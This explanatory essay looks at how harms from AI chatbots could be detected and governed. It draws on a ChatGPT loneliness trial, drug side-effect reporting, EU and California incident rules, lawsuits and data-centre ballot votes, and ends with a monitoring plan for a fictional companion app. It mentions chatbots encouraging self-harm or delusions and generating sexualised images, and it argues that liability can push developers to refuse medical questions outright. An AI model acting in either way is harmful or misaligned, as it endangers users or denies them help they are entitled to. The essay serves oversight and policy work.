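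Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If ChatGPT was making them lonelier, they could not have reported it with a thumbs-down, because there was nothing wrong with the answers it gave. The effect was larger for people who had older accounts, but not for those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day. This fits the idea that a technology matters more once people have built routines around it.

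The result needs to be replicated. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, and effects that barely reach statistical significance often shrink in replications. More of the 14-day group completed the final survey (86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group), and the statistical correction for this difference may not have removed all the bias. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the most dependent users. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group still reported less loneliness and less use of AI, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use.

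Trials like this detect a small harm to many people well but can easily miss a severe harm to a few. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and a simple trial would need nearly 80,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so reports of individual cases would reveal the harm sooner.

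### How doctors report side effects

Drug regulators face the same problem. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of producing even one case. Regulators therefore ask doctors and pharmacists to report suspected side effects once a drug is on sale. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains that these reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials miss.

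The system began with the thalidomide scandal. Around 1960, thousands of women who had taken the sedative during pregnancy had babies with severe birth defects. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the World Health Organization responded with an international monitoring programme, and the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to set up reporting systems.

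One report of a suspected drug reaction proves very little, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Regulators look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If 20 of the 200 reports about a new drug (10%) describe liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the regulator investigates.

Doctors fail to report most drug side effects. A review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir put under-reporting at 94%, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Severe reactions go unreported too. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. One reason is that doctors and nurses don't always recognise a drug reaction. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland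 and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* surveyed 132 health workers, of whom 55 had never reported a reaction. Most of the 55 said they would have reported one if they had noticed it.

A pattern can be visible even when most reactions go unreported. Suppose liver failure makes up 10% of the reactions to one drug and 1% of the reactions to others. If doctors leave out 94% of every kind of reaction to every drug, those percentages will be the same in the reports. The comparison misleads when reporting is uneven, for example after a newspaper story prompts doctors to report one drug's effects and not another's. It's also impossible to tell from the number of reports how many people a drug has hurt.

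Harm from AI would be harder to report than harm from drugs in some ways. Doctors routinely ask patients which medicines they take but rarely which chatbots they use, and a chatbot may have changed by the time anyone reports a problem. But an AI developer, unlike a drug company, has a record of each user's conversations with its product. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to classify more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. With similar software, a developer that received one report of harm could search for other users in the same danger.

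### Who has to report an AI incident?

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. Under *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, a company whose "high-risk" system is involved in such an incident must tell the authorities, investigate, and correct the fault. It must also warn the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The EU has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to monitor news stories, research and incident databases, and to let users and outsiders report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, which must also accept reports from the public.

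| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
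| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

The dates for Article 73 come from a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, titled *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The EU law that postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 doesn't set a new start date for the reporting duty. But the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, and the duty has little to apply to without them.

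All three rules could miss a companion app that encourages one user to harm himself. The EU's high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education and policing, and a companion app doesn't clearly belong in any of them. California's definition mainly covers catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and developers losing control of a model. If the app ran on one of the most powerful models, that model's developer might have to report the case in Europe, but only if it learned of it.

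### Lawsuits, inspectors and bans

An injured person can sue a company even if its other customers are happy. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over her son's death, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, as the tobacco cases did, although a settlement usually ends that process.

Liability often makes a company pay for only part of the harm it does. Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm a year and would cost $2 million to fix. If one victim in ten recognises the harm, sues and wins, the company pays $1 million a year and saves money in the first year by leaving the fault alone. Courts can make up the difference by awarding more than the victim lost, or lawmakers can make cases easier to win. A new EU directive, which is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December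 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence.

Liability can also make companies too cautious. A developer pays when its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but doesn't collect anything when good advice sends someone to hospital in time. So it may refuse medical questions altogether, even if answering them does more good than harm.

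Investigators can find things that victims and their lawyers would not know to ask for, as the *Challenger* commission did when it noticed the effect of cold. The EU law that postponed the rules for high-risk AI, published on EUR-Lex, also gave the EU's AI Office new powers over chatbots that run on their maker's own model and over AI built into the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises, question staff, order access to a system and appoint independent experts. If a company obstructs it, the office can fine the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

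A product rule works even if users like the harmful feature, as some Grok subscribers may have liked its sexualised images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### What Americans voted on in November 2026

Elections let people object to AI whether or not they use it. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against the data centres in all but one of the measures.

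Just over half the data centre measures were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four towns there, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. Some communities in Illinois backed a moratorium on large data centres. Voters were worried about electricity, water, noise and how much land the buildings take up. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) also lists pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

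These votes were about data centres, not about whether chatbots tell the truth or harm teenagers. A resident of Piqua could vote for the ban and ask ChatGPT for a recipe that evening without contradicting herself, because a local data centre would raise her electricity bill and ChatGPT works just as well from one in another state. Opposition to AI can therefore win nearly every local vote while national surveys show more people using it.

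The votes put pressure on AI companies, which need somewhere to build. But developers can't learn from them how to make a model safer, and a company that loses in one town may build in the next. The results also come only from places where someone had put the question on the ballot, so they don't show how the whole country would have voted. Trapnell does cite a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

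### Slow regulators and hasty laws

The EU's delays give critics of regulation plenty of evidence. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them by 16 months, long enough for a chatbot to go through several versions. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on reporting incidents by August 2025 and had still not finalised it in July 2026. That month, the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that would receive the reports.

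Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. They often depend on it for expertise, as American aviation officials did when Boeing employees certified Boeing's planes. The EU's delay isn't proof of capture, since the technical standards that companies needed were late too, but the Forum also attributes the changes to a push for competitiveness. Publishing incident reports makes capture harder to hide, because journalists and rival experts can see what the regulator ignored. California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary from 2027, though with the details anonymised.

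A shocking case can also lead to a bad law. After a death like Adam Raine's, lawmakers might order chatbots to end any conversation that mentions suicide. That would prevent some harmful replies, but it would also abandon people just when they had finally told someone. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by testing a rule on some users first and giving it an expiry date. They could also start by demanding information. The reporting systems set up after thalidomide have lasted for decades partly because they weren't designed on the assumption that the next dangerous drug would resemble thalidomide.

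### A plan for one companion app

Suppose a company is about to launch Wren, a fictional AI companion app, and expects 200,000 adult users. Before the launch, it writes down which harms it will look for and what it will do about each. It will compare later figures with those from the first month so that it doesn't mistake a slow decline for normal.

| Possible harm | Signal that would catch it | Response |
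|---|---|---|
| Wren forgets what users told it | Ratings | Fix the memory |
| Wren's advice damages a friendship | A question two weeks later to a paid random sample | Train on the later answers |
| An update distresses users, who then leave | Sixty paid interviews a month with people who left | Search the logs for similar cases |
| Users see less of other people | A yearly trial of paid breaks | Redesign the app and repeat the trial |
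| Wren encourages suicide or a delusion | An automated search of conversations, and reports from families and doctors | Offer human help at once and call in outside investigators |
| A user gets Wren's help to harass his former partner | A reporting form open to non-users | Block the behaviour and preserve the evidence |
| Managers ignore the other signals | An independent auditor, lawsuits and regulators | Outsiders order the changes |

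The automated search will raise many false alarms. If 20 users a month are in serious danger, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, it will flag 18 people who need help and about 1,000 who don't. Staff would have to review around 34 people a day, which is affordable, but users should know before they sign up that someone may read what they write.

A simple trial to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, like the one in the ChatGPT study, would need about 3,100 people and cost roughly $200,000 at the rates Zhao and colleagues paid. Wren should offer some people much more than $40 a week, because the most attached users would refuse $40. Wren should also exclude anyone at risk of suicide, since suddenly losing a companion can be painful, as Replika's users found. The trial might show that Wren makes people less lonely. The studies of companion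 apps that Zhao and colleagues cite have conflicting results.

The auditor should choose which conversations to examine, rather than letting the company select them, and should report to someone outside the company. Otherwise, if Wren's growth slowed and its managers moved the reviewers to other work, the flagged conversations could go unread while the ratings stayed as high as before.
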